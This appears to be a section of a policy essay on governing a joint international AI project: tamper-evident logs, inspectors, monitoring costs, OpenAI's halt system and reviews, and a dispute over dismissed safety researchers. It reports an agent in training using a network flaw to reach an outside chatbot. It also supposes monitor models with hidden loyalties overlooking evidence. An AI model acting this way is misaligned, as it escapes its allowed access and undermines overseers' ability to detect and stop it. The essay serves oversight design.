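Access logs recording who used which model, with what permissions and how much computing power, would help the members detect rule-breaking. Each entry could include a short code calculated from the previous entry. If a manager later altered or deleted an entry, the codes after it would no longer match the copies the members already held. The codes would not help if the manager had kept an action out of the log, so logging should be built into the system that runs the models, where individual users cannot switch it off.

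No one could read the full logs of 10,000 agents, so the members would have to use AI to search them. Several models from different developers would be preferable, because a model with a hidden loyalty might overlook evidence against its own side.

Equal access to the strongest internal models would let members check what managers told them. If the director-general reported that a new model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, each government's scientists could test the claim themselves. They would need access on the day the project's staff began using the model, not months later when it was ready for release.

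Inspectors would need to come from several countries. If the project had nine members and chose each team of three inspectors by lot from three different countries, managers who had won over two governments would still face at least one inspector from a third. The managers should have no right to reject an inspector, because Iran used that right to exclude experienced IAEA staff.

### What wider access costs

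A secret plan is harder to hide when more people could leak it, and a model is harder to protect for the same reason. If each inspector had a 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 9 per cent with nine inspectors and 36 per cent with 45. A government may also use inspectors for its own intelligence work, as happened with UNSCOM.

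A stolen model could also end overnight the lead that MacAskill's proposed pauses depend on.

The security risk depends heavily on what people can see. Very few people need to be able to copy the model weights, and splitting the key to the weights among the members reduces the risk further. Far more people could safely see a log showing that a team used 5,000 chips for six hours on Tuesday. The content of the team's work would be more sensitive because it might reveal training methods, so the project could limit access to inspectors under contract to the project itself. Governments' scientists could test the strongest models at supervised terminals that recorded every question. They could still learn something dangerous, but they could not copy the model.

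Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, puts the amount at about 20 per cent of the computing power used by the work being monitored. If a joint project monitored all its AI work at that rate, monitoring would take up a sixth of its total computing power. A project in a close race might be tempted to cut monitoring first.

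### OpenAI's halt system and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI has had to stop powerful models quickly and decide what its staff may tell outsiders. Its experience is only a partial guide to a joint project, though, because OpenAI is a company with a single chain of command.

On 20 September 2026 an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI had written in August that it expected teams to pause an activity if nobody cleared a warning within 30 minutes, so the staff broke that rule if it covered this job.

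OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping such jobs. The system covers all the work that models do on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts in the system that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program. The models also stop if Control Room fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide, which was probably the larger part of the delay in September.

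OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes a review of each model before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The move to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

These controls restrain models much better than they restrain executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Any employee may propose that the company publish an incident, but if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. A management group that wanted to hide something would therefore have to get it past the board committee, which relies on others to report problems.

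In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company gave no details.

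The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he had been told that the reason was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was the technical contact for that investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported this. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove. She said she had reported it within minutes.

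Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published little evidence, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. The company may have had good reasons to protect its information, but it may also have made other staff afraid to speak to METR. The researchers feared this and asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. ITER's assessor has the right to question anyone on the staff, but such a right is of little use if staff do not know which questions they can safely answer.

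The letter's recipients included the Safety Advisory Group, so the researchers were partly appealing to management. Politicians outside the company had even less power. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight existed. The representatives' letter could not compel the company to do either.

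### Who would hold these powers

If a joint project copied OpenAI's halt system and reviews almost unchanged, its managers could still control both, so the treaty would have to specify who could use each power.

| Power | Possible holder in a joint project | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a job | Any duty officer, alone | Needless stoppages |
| Restarting it | Two officers from different countries, neither from the team that ran the job | The two may simply trust the team |
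| Letting staff use a new model | A standing panel of the members' experts | It relies on test results from managers |
| Telling members about an incident | An automatic report to all of them | A member may leak it |
| Dismissing safety, security or audit staff | The director-general, subject to an outside appeal | Slower removal of a real spy |

Stopping a job should be easier than restarting it, because a needless halt usually wastes some time and money while a dangerous job may do lasting harm. The project could also suspend a suspected spy's access at once and leave the dismissal to the appeal body. That body would have to be outside management and probably outside national courts, since international organisations usually have immunity from them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests strengthening American whistleblower law, but a stronger law might not protect the staff of a joint project.

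A council that met twice a year could not do any of this work. The panel would have to be available every day, as the IMF's Executive Board nearly is. Its experts would soon know far more than the governments that sent them, and they could become part of the management group they were supposed to check. Short terms would reduce this danger, but the governments would keep losing people who had learned how the project worked.

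Under the plan Forethought published, the United States would control day-to-day matters, including halting a job, opening a log and granting access to a model. Unless the treaty listed these powers separately, the director-general, the company building the models and the officers at the halt switch could all answer to the United States. The other founders might then learn of any misuse only if someone inside the project told them.
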